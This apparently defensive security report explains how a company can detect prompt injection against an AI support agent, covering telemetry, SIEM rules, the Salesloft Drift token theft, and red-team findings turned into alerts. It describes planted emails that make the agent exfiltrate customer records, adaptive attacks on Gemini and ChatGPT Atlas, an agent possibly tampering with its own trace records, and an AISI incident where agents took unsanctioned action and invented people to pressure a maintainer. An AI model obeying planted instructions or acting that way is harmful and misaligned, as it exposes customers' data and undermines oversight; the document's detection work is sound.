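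The cost of storage depends heavily on the agent. Suppose the support agent handles 5,000 emails a day, with four model calls per email and about 10 kilobytes of text per call. It produces 200 megabytes a day, or 18 gigabytes over 90 days, which is cheap to store. An agent that handles the same number of tasks, but makes 50 model calls per task with 100,000 tokens of input each, produces far more. At about four characters per token, that is 100 gigabytes a day, or 9 terabytes over 90 days. Much of this text is repeated because each call usually includes the history of earlier calls. Storing each message only once would reduce the total considerably.

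Privacy is the harder problem, because customers put addresses, health details and sometimes passwords in emails to a support desk, and tools can return access keys. After the attack in the example, the trace contains a copy of the forty stolen records. If the company sends full traces to its SIEM, everyone who can search the SIEM can read them, and so can an intruder who gets in. Captured text can also spread the attack if the SOC uses a language model to triage alerts, since that model may read the planted instructions along with the rest of the trace.

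For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. The text can then have stricter access rules than the trace. An analyst would see that the agent had made forty lookups and could request the text for that one task. The code that uploads the text can also remove card numbers or passwords first. But the project had not yet documented a common way to record the references, so each company had to invent its own and configure its SIEM to follow them.

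A company can also capture some fields and leave out others. For `lookup_customer`, it could keep the arguments, which contain customer numbers, and discard the results, which contain the records. It would still know whose data the agent had opened. For `send_email`, it could keep the recipient and remove the body. The planted email is harder to redact, because removing everything sensitive may also remove what the analyst needs. The company could instead keep the original in the mailbox and record its message number in the trace.

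A company that captures the text also has to decide how long to keep it. After the Medicare case, 30 days looks too short. A company might keep the spans for a year and the text for 90 days. Six months later, it could still see that the agent had made forty lookups, but probably not why.

### Whether a stable version exists

Sources from 2026 contradict each other on the status of these conventions. Shah's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (22 June 2026) reported that the project had released a stable specification that month, but the project's own records don't support this.

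In version 1.42.0 of its general conventions, OpenTelemetry moved the generative-AI part to a separate repository. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a newsletter from a monitoring-software vendor, explains that the group responsible could then work without waiting for the main release cycle. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directs readers to the new repository. A public index of code projects lists the repository (OpenTelemetry, 2026) as created on 5 May. A copy of OpenTelemetry's front page for the repository lists no published releases and has "TODO" in place of the schema address, which telemetry can include to show which version of the conventions it follows.

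Wang checked the repository on 21 August and found that the conventions still had the status "Development" and no official release. The summaries in Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* for the months up to October don't mention a stable release either. Shah's sample code also uses the field `gen_ai.system`, which the project replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37, according to Greptime (2026), a maker of software for storing telemetry. Shah most likely mistook the move, or work in progress, for a stable release.

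The field names that a SOC's rules rely on can change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says existing recording code that uses version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names by default. Developers get the newer names by adding `gen_ai_latest_experimental` to the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. A company with two agents may therefore receive `gen_ai.system` from one and `gen_ai.provider.name` from the other, and a rule that looks for only one name will miss the other agent's activity without producing an error. In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), a Datadog engineer, lists such silent failures among the reasons to care about the specification.

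The company is better off adopting the conventions now than waiting for a stable version, because records with outdated field names are more useful to an investigator than no records. It can write down which version each agent uses and translate the field names before the records reach the SIEM. After each software update, it can send a test email and check that the expected fields still arrive.

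### Identity and authority

A trace has identifiers for the agent and the conversation, but the conventions' fields for an agent run don't include the person who made the request or the account the agent used to log in to the database. `gen_ai.agent.id` might be `support-agent-7`, while the agent's database account is `svc_crm_02`. Someone has to maintain a list that matches agents to their accounts, and update it whenever a developer gives an agent a new account.

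Version 1.58.0 of OpenTelemetry's main specification recently introduced context-scoped attributes, which could make part of this easier by attaching a field to everything a program emits during a particular task. The support agent's software could set the sender's customer number once, when it opens the email, and every later span and log entry from that task would include it. Datadog says that the feature is optional and that the software libraries have not yet adopted it.

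If the SIEM had the sender's identity, it could compare the customer number in each lookup with the sender's own. This rule would be much better than counting lookups because it would raise an alert on the theft of even one record. It would also raise false alarms when people write on behalf of relatives or from addresses the company doesn't know, and it would miss an attacker who writes from the victim's own address.

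Knowing who took an action doesn't show whether it was properly authorized. The database allowed all forty lookups, but nobody at the company had decided that this sender should see those customers' records. An investigator needs to know which permission allowed each lookup, what policy applied at the time, and whether a person approved it. Wang notes that the program running an agent can log approvals, but a gateway (a checkpoint that model traffic passes through) can't infer them from the traffic. He also warns that a gateway doesn't provide a complete trace of an agent, which is more credible from him than from a rival because his employer, TrueFoundry, sells one.

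### Joining the trace to other logs

The database log can confirm which account read which rows, and the mail server's log can confirm where the message went. Network and cloud logs cover activity that no span describes. If a tool runs a program, the trace may contain a single `execute_tool` span, while the network log shows that the program contacted a dozen outside addresses.

The simplest way to join these records is to put the trace identifier in all of them. An agent can send it in a standard header with each request, and a database service that the company runs can write it to its log. In October, Datadog reported that one OpenTelemetry tool can now add the identifiers to logs that services already write. An outside email provider usually has no record of the company's trace identifier, so the analyst has to match the outgoing message by its message number, recipient and time.

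Matching by time works only if the clocks agree. If the agent handles ten emails a minute and the database clock may be wrong by up to 30 seconds either way, about ten tasks could have caused any given lookup. A larger error can make a lookup appear to come before the email that triggered it, and an analyst may then rule out the right email. Keeping the clocks synchronised takes little effort. Recording when the SIEM received each entry also helps, because a growing gap between that time and the entry's own timestamp points to a bad clock or a delay in delivery.

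Many security teams also convert records from different products to one format before they write rules. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard for this. It classifies events by what happened, so the agent's lookups would fit its datastore activity class and the outgoing message would fit its email activity class. An employee's lookups would also count as datastore activity, so one rule about bulk access to customer records could cover both people and agents.

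That arrangement works less well for prompt injection, because the decisive step happens when the model reads the email, before either event. An OCSF database event can be accurate and still contain no sign of that step. The conversion therefore has to keep the trace, agent and conversation identifiers on every event. Without them, the analyst can connect the forty database events to the one email event only by their times. The original trace should also stay available, since a general security format is unlikely to have a place for every `gen_ai` field.

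### Traces that never arrive

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A tenth of the traces gives a good estimate of the average response time, but sampling can cause a company to miss most attacks. If the company keeps 10 per cent of traces at random and its rule catches 80 per cent of the attacks in those traces, recall for a single attack is 8 per cent. A year without alerts would then lower the earlier 20 per cent estimate of the probability of a successful attack only to about 19 per cent.

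Random sampling usually happens when the task begins. OpenTelemetry lists the fields of a model call that should be available at that point, such as the operation, provider and model, but none of them would distinguish the planted email from an ordinary complaint. The company could instead wait until the task has finished and keep only certain traces, usually the slow ones and those with errors. The attacked task may have no errors, though. The company could also keep every trace with more than five lookups, but it would still lose the traces of attacks it hadn't thought of.

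Waiting also means holding the spans in memory. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, an article on the program that receives and forwards telemetry, warns that the program starts dropping data when it reaches its memory limit. Data loss therefore tends to be greatest during the most serious incidents, when the load is highest.

When content is stored separately from the trace, OpenTelemetry recommends that the upload code run whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The content store could then hold the planted email even though the sampler dropped the span that references it. For a support agent with 5,000 short tasks a day, exempting the security records from sampling is simpler.

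### Protecting the records from the agent

The code that creates spans usually runs inside the agent's own program. An agent with only email and database tools can't do much to interfere with that code, but one that can run commands on its own machine might change the content capture setting, stop the program that forwards spans, or send false spans. An agent could also remove records without intending to hide anything, for example by deleting log files to free up disk space.

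The usual protection is to send each span to another machine as soon as it is complete, and store it where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them. The receiving program needs protection too. Datadog describes a batch of issues filed on 22 June that included resource exhaustion and injection problems in several of the program's components, and advises a review wherever untrusted data can reach them, such as when an agent reads strangers' emails and records their text. Under the project's security policy, a bug that lets an authenticated sender overload the receiver doesn't get a public vulnerability number, though the project still fixes it, so a security team that only follows the public lists could miss the fix.

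David S recommends regular test markers for logs in general. These would show if the records stopped completely, but not if an agent reported only some of its lookups.

The company can catch that by comparing the trace with a log that the agent doesn't control. If the database log shows 40 lookups by the agent's account between 10:42 and 10:43 and the traces contain only 3, the other 37 may be missing because nobody instrumented a tool, because the traces were sampled, or because someone used the agent's password from elsewhere. The comparison requires no captured text, so the company can start it before deciding what its privacy rules allow.

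## What the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach shows about posture findings

If a company's database log contains lookups by its agent's account that match nothing in the agent's traces, someone else may be using the agent's credentials. This happened to hundreds of companies in August 2025. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on their websites, to Salesforce, an online service where they keep customer records and support correspondence. Attackers stole the access tokens that Drift used for these connections and read the data directly.

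An access token is a string of characters that one program sends to another instead of a password. Under OAuth, the usual standard for connecting online services, a user or administrator approves a connection once, and the connected program receives a token with the approved permissions. Many of these tokens work for anyone who has a copy.

The attackers targeted the tokens. They planted no instructions for the model, and the chat agent took no part in the theft, so even a complete record of the agent's model calls and tool use would have shown no sign of it. But the theft depended partly on how customers had set up the connection, and customers could have found several of the weaknesses in advance.

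### Ten days in August

Salesloft, which owns Drift, traced the theft to its account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The Record's *Salesloft* reports that an intruder had access to that account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens. As of early September, Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*.

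*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the campaign, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and access keys, which Google considers their main aim.

The usual count of affected organisations is 700, but sources use it differently. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* counts more than 700 customers as targeted, including Okta, a login software company from which the attackers got nothing. Nearly 40 companies had publicly said the campaign involved them.

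One of these was Cloudflare (2025), which runs internet infrastructure and used Drift on its website. It published a timeline from its logs, with times in UTC:

| Time | Activity in the logs |
|---|---|
| 9 August, 11:51 | A failed attempt to check whether a Cloudflare customer's access token works |
| 12 August, 22:14 | A login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential, then a request for a list of the kinds of data stored there |
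| 13 August, 19:33 | A broad query of support cases, which returns a large amount of data |
| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counts of accounts, contacts and users, and a check of how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16 August, 19:28 | A count of all support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18 | A bulk export of the text of the support cases, from a new internet address |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deletion of the export job |

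Deleting the job hid the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesloft had cancelled the tokens on 20 August and published a notice about a "security issue". According to Krebs on Security (2025), in the notice Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. Cloudflare says it had no indication then that the issue concerned it. Its response began only on 23 August, six days after the export, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it about the unusual activity.

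Other customers also learned of the attack from outside. Zscaler, a security company, got its first alert from Salesforce a week after the thefts had ended. Okta searched its logs after hearing the news and found failed attempts to use its token. Drift's token was valid and Salesforce expected Drift to connect, so a rule about suspicious logins had little to detect. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths* (2026) gives this as the general reason thefts through approved connections are hard to notice.

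### Weaknesses that were there beforehand

A review of the Drift connection on 7 August, the day before the thefts began, could have produced these findings at one customer or another:

| Posture finding | What happened next |
|---|---|
| The token works from any internet address | Attackers used stolen tokens from rented servers, and Okta's address restriction blocked them |
| The token can read more than a chat agent is likely to need | At Cloudflare, it could export the text of the support cases |
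| The token belongs to a product the company has stopped using | Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked |
| Support records contain passwords and keys | Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also concluded that Drift had far more access to Salesforce than a chatbot needs, and that companies often approve a connection and never review it.

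The address restriction has the best evidence behind it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from listed addresses, so the stolen token failed when the attackers connected from somewhere else. The same campaign succeeded against companies without this setting. Okta is only one company, but the blocked requests in its logs show how the control worked.

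The address restriction might not stop a more careful attacker. The intruder had been inside Drift's own cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from an address on Okta's list. Okta also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to the program that requested it so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. Okta sells products that support this method. The method would also fail if the intruder could run commands inside the program that holds the token.

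### What an inventory of AI systems contains

To find such weaknesses routinely, a company needs a list of its AI systems and what they can reach. Vendors sell tools for this under the name AI security posture management. The entry for the support agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | `model-a`, from an outside provider |
| Agent | `support-agent-7` |
| Connectors | Support mailbox, customer database, outgoing email |
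| Data sources | Emails from anyone, all customer records |
| Permissions | The account `svc_crm_02` can read every record, and the email tool can write to any address |
| Owner | The manager of customer support |

The tools fill in most of these fields by searching several places, each with gaps:

| Where the tool looks | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and agent-building platforms | Models and agents built there | Agents on employees' laptops or inside a vendor's product |
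| Lists of approved app connections | Connectors, their permissions and who approved them | Connections that use a copied key or password |
| Code repositories | Tools and settings that developers gave an agent | Settings that someone changed after release |
| Network and browser logs | Visits to known AI services | New services, personal devices, and what a service may read |

A person usually has to identify a connection's owner, because the employee who approved it may have left or may not know what it is for. The permissions also need checking, because an agent's settings may list access that the database refuses or omit access that the agent's account has through a group.

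Microsoft's tool Defender for Cloud Apps covers part of this. Microsoft says in *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) that it worked with Salesforce to record which connected app was responsible for an activity and to provide more detail about apps' permissions. Miller notes in *Defender Helps Discover and Remediate OAuth Attacks* (2026) that the tool can help identify problem behaviour by connected apps but can't prevent it outright.

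No customer's tool could have shown how Salesloft stored its tokens. Sam Curry, Zscaler's chief information security officer, told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably those of hundreds of other customers.

An inventory also helps after an attack is discovered. Salesloft first said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google warned that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. CyberScoop counted 58 outside tools that Drift could connect to. A customer with a list of its own Drift connections could have cancelled them all at the first warning, without waiting for Salesloft to establish which were affected.

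### An AI tool nobody had registered

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had a breach in 2026 through an AI tool. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to a compromise at Context.ai, the tool's maker. Context.ai says in its *Security Update* that Vercel wasn't a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its AI Office Suite with a work account. The employee had granted the tool "Allow All" permissions, according to the statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026).

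In March, Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its cloud environment and notified one customer it believed was affected. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens too. The attacker used a token to enter the employee's Google Workspace account, moved from there into Vercel's internal systems, and began listing customers' environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. A timeline by the security company Trend Micro classes these steps as confirmed. Vercel announced the breach on 19 April. One Vercel customer says OpenAI had warned it about a leaked key nine days earlier, but Trend Micro found only one source for this.

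As with Drift, the attacker used a token, and there is no sign that anyone manipulated a model. An inventory based on purchases or approved AI projects would have left this tool out. A list of the apps employees had connected to Google Workspace should have included it and the permissions they had granted it. The company could also have required an administrator to approve such broad access.

### Why three ordinary permissions are dangerous together

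Each of the support agent's abilities is reasonable for customer support, but together they let a stranger steal private data by sending an email. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An inventory tool can look for this combination by checking each agent's connectors and permissions.

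A tool that checks agents has to follow data from one agent to the next, because checking them one at a time can miss risks that involve more than one agent. If the support agent loses its email tool but still writes summaries into a ticket system, a second agent that reads the tickets and emails suppliers could pass on both the planted instructions and the private data.

In theory, removing any one of the three abilities breaks the combination, but some are much harder to remove. The support agent has to read emails from strangers, and limiting it to replies wouldn't stop an attacker who asks for the records in the reply. It is better to restrict its lookups to the sender's own record, following the rule David C cites.

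If the agent's software enforces this limit by checking the customer number while `svc_crm_02` can still read the whole database, the limit stops the planted email but not someone who steals the account's credentials, as happened at Drift. A separate service could instead identify the sender and issue a token that opens one record for a few minutes. An injected instruction or a stolen token would then expose very little data. The service would still need a reliable way to identify senders, because an attacker can forge an email address.

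### What to do while the weakness remains

The database team might need six weeks to build that service. In the meantime, the SOC can treat alerts about the agent as more serious and write a temporary detection rule.

The rule that raises an alert when one task contains more than five customer lookups might also apply to an internal agent that prepares account summaries for sales staff. That agent reads no outside text and can't send anything. When an alert arrives, the SIEM can look up the agent's identifier in a copy of the inventory. It leaves the severity at low for the sales agent and sets it to high for an agent with all three abilities. It can also attach the finding to the alert, so the analyst immediately sees that the agent can send records to any address.

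The two alerts differ mainly in how much damage an attack could do. An open finding doesn't prove that forty lookups were malicious. Raising severity also stops working if the company does it too often. If a team has time for 20 of its 100 daily alerts, moving 10 to the front helps, but moving 80 to the front means the team still has to choose among those 80.

Until the weakness is repaired, a temporary rule should detect any use of it. For the support agent, the rule could compare the customer number in each lookup with the sender's own. After the repair, the database should refuse lookups of anyone else's record. The company can then replace the rule with one that reports refusals, which may be the first sign of an attempted attack. If a lookup of someone else's record succeeds, the repair has failed.

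Cloudflare's timeline allows a rough test of such rules in hindsight. If the company had known which addresses Drift normally used, a rule for logins from any other address would probably have raised an alert at 22:14 on 12 August, about 21 hours before the first large query and four and a half days before the bulk export. The rule would have needed exact addresses, because the attackers first connected from AWS, where Drift also ran. A rule for bulk exports by the chat agent's account would have raised an alert only when the export started. The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. Few analysts could have stopped it in that time, though a program that disabled the token might have.

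Such rules need logs that not every customer has. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recommends reviewing Salesforce's detailed activity logs, which are available only if the customer has switched them on. Missing logs are therefore also a posture finding, and a temporary rule can't compensate for them.

### Whether findings only make the list longer

Sceptics of posture tools argue that companies already know about more weaknesses than they can fix, and that another scanner only lengthens the list. Zscaler's experience supports them. Zscaler knew that its Drift token was still active and planned to retire it by the end of August, after checking that nothing still depended on it, but attackers used the token before then. Okta's fix worked but took a lot of effort, including moving all its employees onto a network with known addresses. Okta also says that many online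 services don't offer address restrictions, so a customer may be able to fix the weakness only by disconnecting the service.

Good figures on how quickly companies repair the weaknesses that AI posture tools find don't seem to be public. Suppose a tool reports 40 findings a month and staff fix 25. After a year, 180 remain open. If one finding in ten concerns an agent with the dangerous combination, there will be 48 of those over the year. About 18 of them will still be open if staff choose what to fix at random. If staff always start with the dangerous ones, they can fix all 48 and have time for 252 others. The backlog is 180 findings in both cases, so its length is a poor measure of whether the tool is useful.

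Zscaler's token also shows how an unfixed finding can help detect an attack. The company had stopped using Drift, so any use of the token after July was either an attack or a forgotten program that still depended on it. An alert on any use of the token would have caught the theft with very few false alarms. It would also have shown whether any program still depended on the token, the question that was delaying the repair.

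A breach in June 2026 suggests that this applies more widely. According to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), attackers entered Klue, a market research platform, with a long-unused credential from an abandoned prototype. They then added code that collected customers' tokens for Salesforce and other services. Klue could have deleted the credential or raised an alert the first time anyone used it.

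Temporary rules are harder to justify for credentials in daily use. If each of the 180 open findings had its own rule and each rule produced two false alarms a day, the SOC would get 360 more alerts daily. The company can support such rules only for its worst findings, and should give each one an end date so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

Unfinished repairs can also matter long after a breach. In January 2026, five months after the Drift thefts, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) links them to data stolen in the Drift campaign. Cory Michal of AppOmni, which sells security for online services, told IT Brew that cancelling the Drift tokens had closed the original route, but that other keys the attackers appear to have found in the stolen data would work until each customer replaced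 them.

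## How a successful test attack becomes an alert

The company with the support agent needs about six weeks to stop the agent's account from opening every customer record, and until then it relies on a detection rule. A successful test attack helps in writing that rule because it leaves a trace of the activity the rule must recognise. If the finding goes only to the developers, they may repair the agent and close the ticket, and the SOC will be no better at noticing the next attack.

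The rest of this section follows one finding until it becomes a working alert. The support agent's numbers are invented.

### Recording the attack

A tester sent the agent a complaint about a late delivery, followed by instructions to look up another customer and email the record to an outside address. The other customer was a dummy. The agent complied in 3 of 10 tries. Anyone who wants to repeat the test in three months will need more than this summary:

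| Item | Entry in the finding |
|---|---|
| Planted text | The complete email, including headers and attachments |
| AI system | The exact version of `model-a`, the agent's version, its standing instructions and its three tools |
| Permissions | `svc_crm_02` can read every record, and the email tool can write to any address |
| Starting state | The contents of the test mailbox and the dummy customer's record |
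| Test for success | `send_email` runs with the tester's address as recipient and the dummy record in the body |
| Result | 3 of 10 tries, with the trace identifiers of all ten |

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted an attack on Google's Gemini models as successful only if the model called the tool and passed the private data to the attacker. They often saw the model send an email containing the word "PLACEHOLDER" where the data should have been. If the support agent did this, the theft would have failed, but the attacker would still have taken control of the agent, so the tester should record it as a separate result.

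The traces of the seven failed tries are worth keeping too, because in some the agent may have opened the dummy record before stopping, and a rule could also detect that step.

### Why one run is not enough

If the tester had tried the email only once, the attack would have had a 70 per cent chance of failing, and the company might have concluded that the agent was safe. An attack that works with probability *p* on each independent try has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of working at least once in *n* tries. If *p* is 30 per cent, seven tries give a 92 per cent chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

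Rarer behaviour takes many more test runs to find. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

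The same arithmetic applies to this incident, although it wasn't a prompt injection, since nobody had planted instructions for the agents. Ten in 122 is 8.2 per cent. At that rate, a single run would miss the behaviour 92 times out of 100, and it would take 27 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
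|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 27 |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 80 |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | Unknown | Unknown |

The figure of 27 therefore describes a mixture of models that no company would run. Someone who tested only GPT-5.6 Sol 27 times would have roughly an even chance of seeing nothing. That estimate rests on one run in 35, which is too little evidence for a reliable rate.

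The formula also assumes that each run is independent, but AISI's runs were not. One agent left public messages and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. When failures cluster like this, 27 runs can all fall between clusters, so more may be needed. The support agent's tester can avoid this problem by restoring the mailbox and database before every try. Otherwise, the planted email from the first try may still be there during the second.

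### Separating the wording from the behaviour

A rule based on the finding could look for the text of the email, such as the phrase that introduces the instructions, or for what the agent did after reading it. A simple way to separate the two is to have a second tester rewrite the email completely, perhaps in another language, until the attack works again, and then compare the traces. Whatever the traces have in common is a good candidate for the rule.

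In both traces, the agent looks up someone other than the sender, then emails an outside address. The description needs the right level of detail. "The agent opened the dummy customer's record" fits only the test, while "the agent looked up a customer and sent an email" fits almost every task of the day.

Next, the tester checks whether the telemetry contains each part of this behaviour:

| Part of the behaviour | Where it should appear | What may be missing |
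|---|---|---|
| Who sent the incoming email | A customer number that the agent's software adds to the trace | The conventions have no standard field for it |
| Whose record the agent opened | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` on the `lookup_customer` span | The field is off unless a developer opts in |
| Where the outgoing email went | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` on the `send_email` span | The same |

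It's important to look for these values in the SIEM itself, because a developer's dashboard may show fields that never reach it. If the customer numbers are missing from the SIEM, the logging has to be repaired before anyone can write the rule.

AISI got this kind of evidence from another exercise, in which it used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. The exercise found misconfigurations and showed that defenders could see some of the test activity. AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged unexpected traffic from the environment under test and the models' repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

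### Writing the rule

The rule raises an alert if both of these happen in one trace:

1. `lookup_customer` opens a record whose customer number differs from the sender's.
2. `send_email` then sends a message to an address outside the company.

The second condition removes many harmless cases, such as a lookup that the agent abandons, but the alert then appears only after the data has left. The company could add a low-severity alert for the first condition alone, or have a program hold the outgoing email until someone has reviewed it.

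The rule must also cover senders whose addresses aren't in the customer database. If it skipped their emails, an attacker could avoid the alert by writing from a new address. The company therefore counts an unknown sender as a mismatch. This is practical only because the agent is instructed to ask unknown senders to log in before it opens any record, so lookups in response to their emails are normally rare.

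### Fifty variants of the attack

One email is a poor test of the rule because the rule's author was looking at it when he wrote the rule. The testers write new versions that vary the language, where the instructions are hidden, how many records they ask for and where the data should go. They keep trying until they have 50 that have each worked at least once, then run the rule on the traces, and it catches 38 of the 50.

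The 12 misses are more informative than the score:

| Missed variants | Number | Why the rule missed them | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email appears to come from the victim's own address | 5 | The two customer numbers match | Treat the sender as unknown unless the mail server has verified the address |
| The agent copies data from other customers' emails | 4 | It never calls `lookup_customer` | Add a rule for reading unrelated conversations |
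| The agent searches by name | 3 | The lookup's arguments contain no customer number | Log the number of the record that the database returned |

The last repair is easy and would raise the score to 41 of 50, though the testers would need fresh variants to confirm the improvement.

The score of 76 per cent depends on which emails the testers chose. Even if the emails were a random sample of real attacks, the 95 per cent lower bound on recall would be about 64 per cent. The same rule might have scored 90 per cent if the testers had written 45 rewordings of the original email and only 5 emails that appeared to come from the victim. It is better to report the result for each kind of attack separately, and to test the analysts' part in the unannounced drills.

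### A hundred thousand ordinary tasks

The company also runs the rule on records of 100,000 ordinary tasks, which is 20 days of email for this agent. The rule raises 12 alerts, a false-positive rate of 0.012 per cent, or about four alerts a week. A rule with a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, like the one in the opening example, would raise about 100 alerts a day on the same traffic.

Most of the four weekly alerts will still be false. If one task in 100,000 is a successful attack and the rule detects 76 per cent of these attacks, there are about 16 false alarms for each real one, so precision is about 6 per cent. That would be unworkable for a rule that fired 100 times a day, but at four alerts a week, and perhaps 15 minutes each, the SOC would spend an hour a week on them.

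Someone should read all 12 emails before calling them false alarms, because traffic assumed to be ordinary may contain an attack that nobody noticed. Suppose nine are from people asking about a relative's order and three from customers using a new address. The company might then exempt relatives whom a customer has registered. The exemption would also help an attacker who controls a registered relative's mailbox, so the testers should run the variants again with that case added. Twenty days of spring traffic are also a poor guide to December, when many people write about parcels for somebody else.

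### Severity and owner

The rule gets high severity because the agent has all three abilities of the lethal trifecta. The alert should include the incoming email, the customer numbers, the recipient and a link to the red-team finding.

The SOC owns the alert but doesn't control the fields the rule depends on. A named developer of the support agent should own those fields. Otherwise, someone may rename `lookup_customer` during routine work without knowing that a security rule uses that name.

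### Training a detector on a few attacks

The company made its 50 variants by hand, and researchers have tested the same method on a larger scale. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a defence can learn from very few jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce harmful material that its developer trained it to refuse. They used six jailbreaking strategies against three models, all now old. For each strategy, the defence received as few as one successful example, and a language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it.

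The best of the five methods tested trained a classifier, a model that decides whether to block an input, on the imitations. With one example per strategy, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. It blocked few additional harmless requests. Another method had a language model write text patterns for a filter. It cut the success rate of attacks like the examples by a factor of more than 15, but lost much more of its effect on the unseen variants than the classifier did.

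Adding 1,000 imitations for each strategy cut the share of attacks that got past the trained classifier from about 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, counting familiar and unseen variants together. This is a good reason to write 50 variants of the planted email instead of five, and to have a model help write them.

The results don't transfer directly to the support agent. A jailbreak comes from the user, while the planted email reaches the agent as data. The method also assumes someone discovers the first successful attack soon after it happens. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single failure can do serious damage, and one successful email to the support agent can expose forty customers. Their unseen variants came from a fixed set, and no attacker studied the finished classifier to find a way around it.

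### When the attacker adapts

Shi and colleagues tested attackers who respond to a defence, using programs that repeatedly rewrote the planted text according to how the model reacted. They ran three such programs against eight defences for Gemini 2.0, developing the text once without the defence in place and once with it. In 16 of the 24 combinations of program and defence, attacks developed against the defence did at least as well as those developed without it.

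One of the eight was a filter for improbable text, which the researchers set to flag 1 per cent of harmless inputs. The best attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time, even without adapting to the filter. At the same setting, the support agent's 5,000 daily emails would produce 50 false alarms.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. The researchers first tested it by replaying 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for the older model, and the success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. New attacks aimed at Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often. The best one extracted a passport number in 53.6 per cent of tests through the email tool and in 94.6 per cent through the calendar tool, which the training had left out. Shi and colleagues say the replay alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

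The contrast between 18 and 94.6 per cent somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is an average over many prompts and five tools, while the second is for the best text in one scenario. The tests also left out the other safeguards that Google places around the released model. Still, only the best text matters to an attacker who needs just one email that works.

OpenAI built an adaptive attacker to test ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the attacker as a language model that learned by trial and error to write planted text. It can try each draft on a simulated copy of the agent and read a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before revising it. One of its emails made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive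 when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

When this attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and uses the traces to look for improvements elsewhere, including in monitoring. OpenAI says the approach shows early promise but gives no success rates from before or after an update, so its effect is hard to judge. The attacker can also read reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to users, which gives it an advantage over outsiders. Few companies could train such an attacker, but any company can pass the traces of its test attacks to the people who write its detection rules.

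Detectors tuned to known attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. Rules about behaviour may last longer, because an attacker can reword an email endlessly but still has to get the data out. The support agent has three tools and one database account, which limits the ways to do that. The testers found two that the rule missed, and developers will create more whenever they give the agent a new tool.

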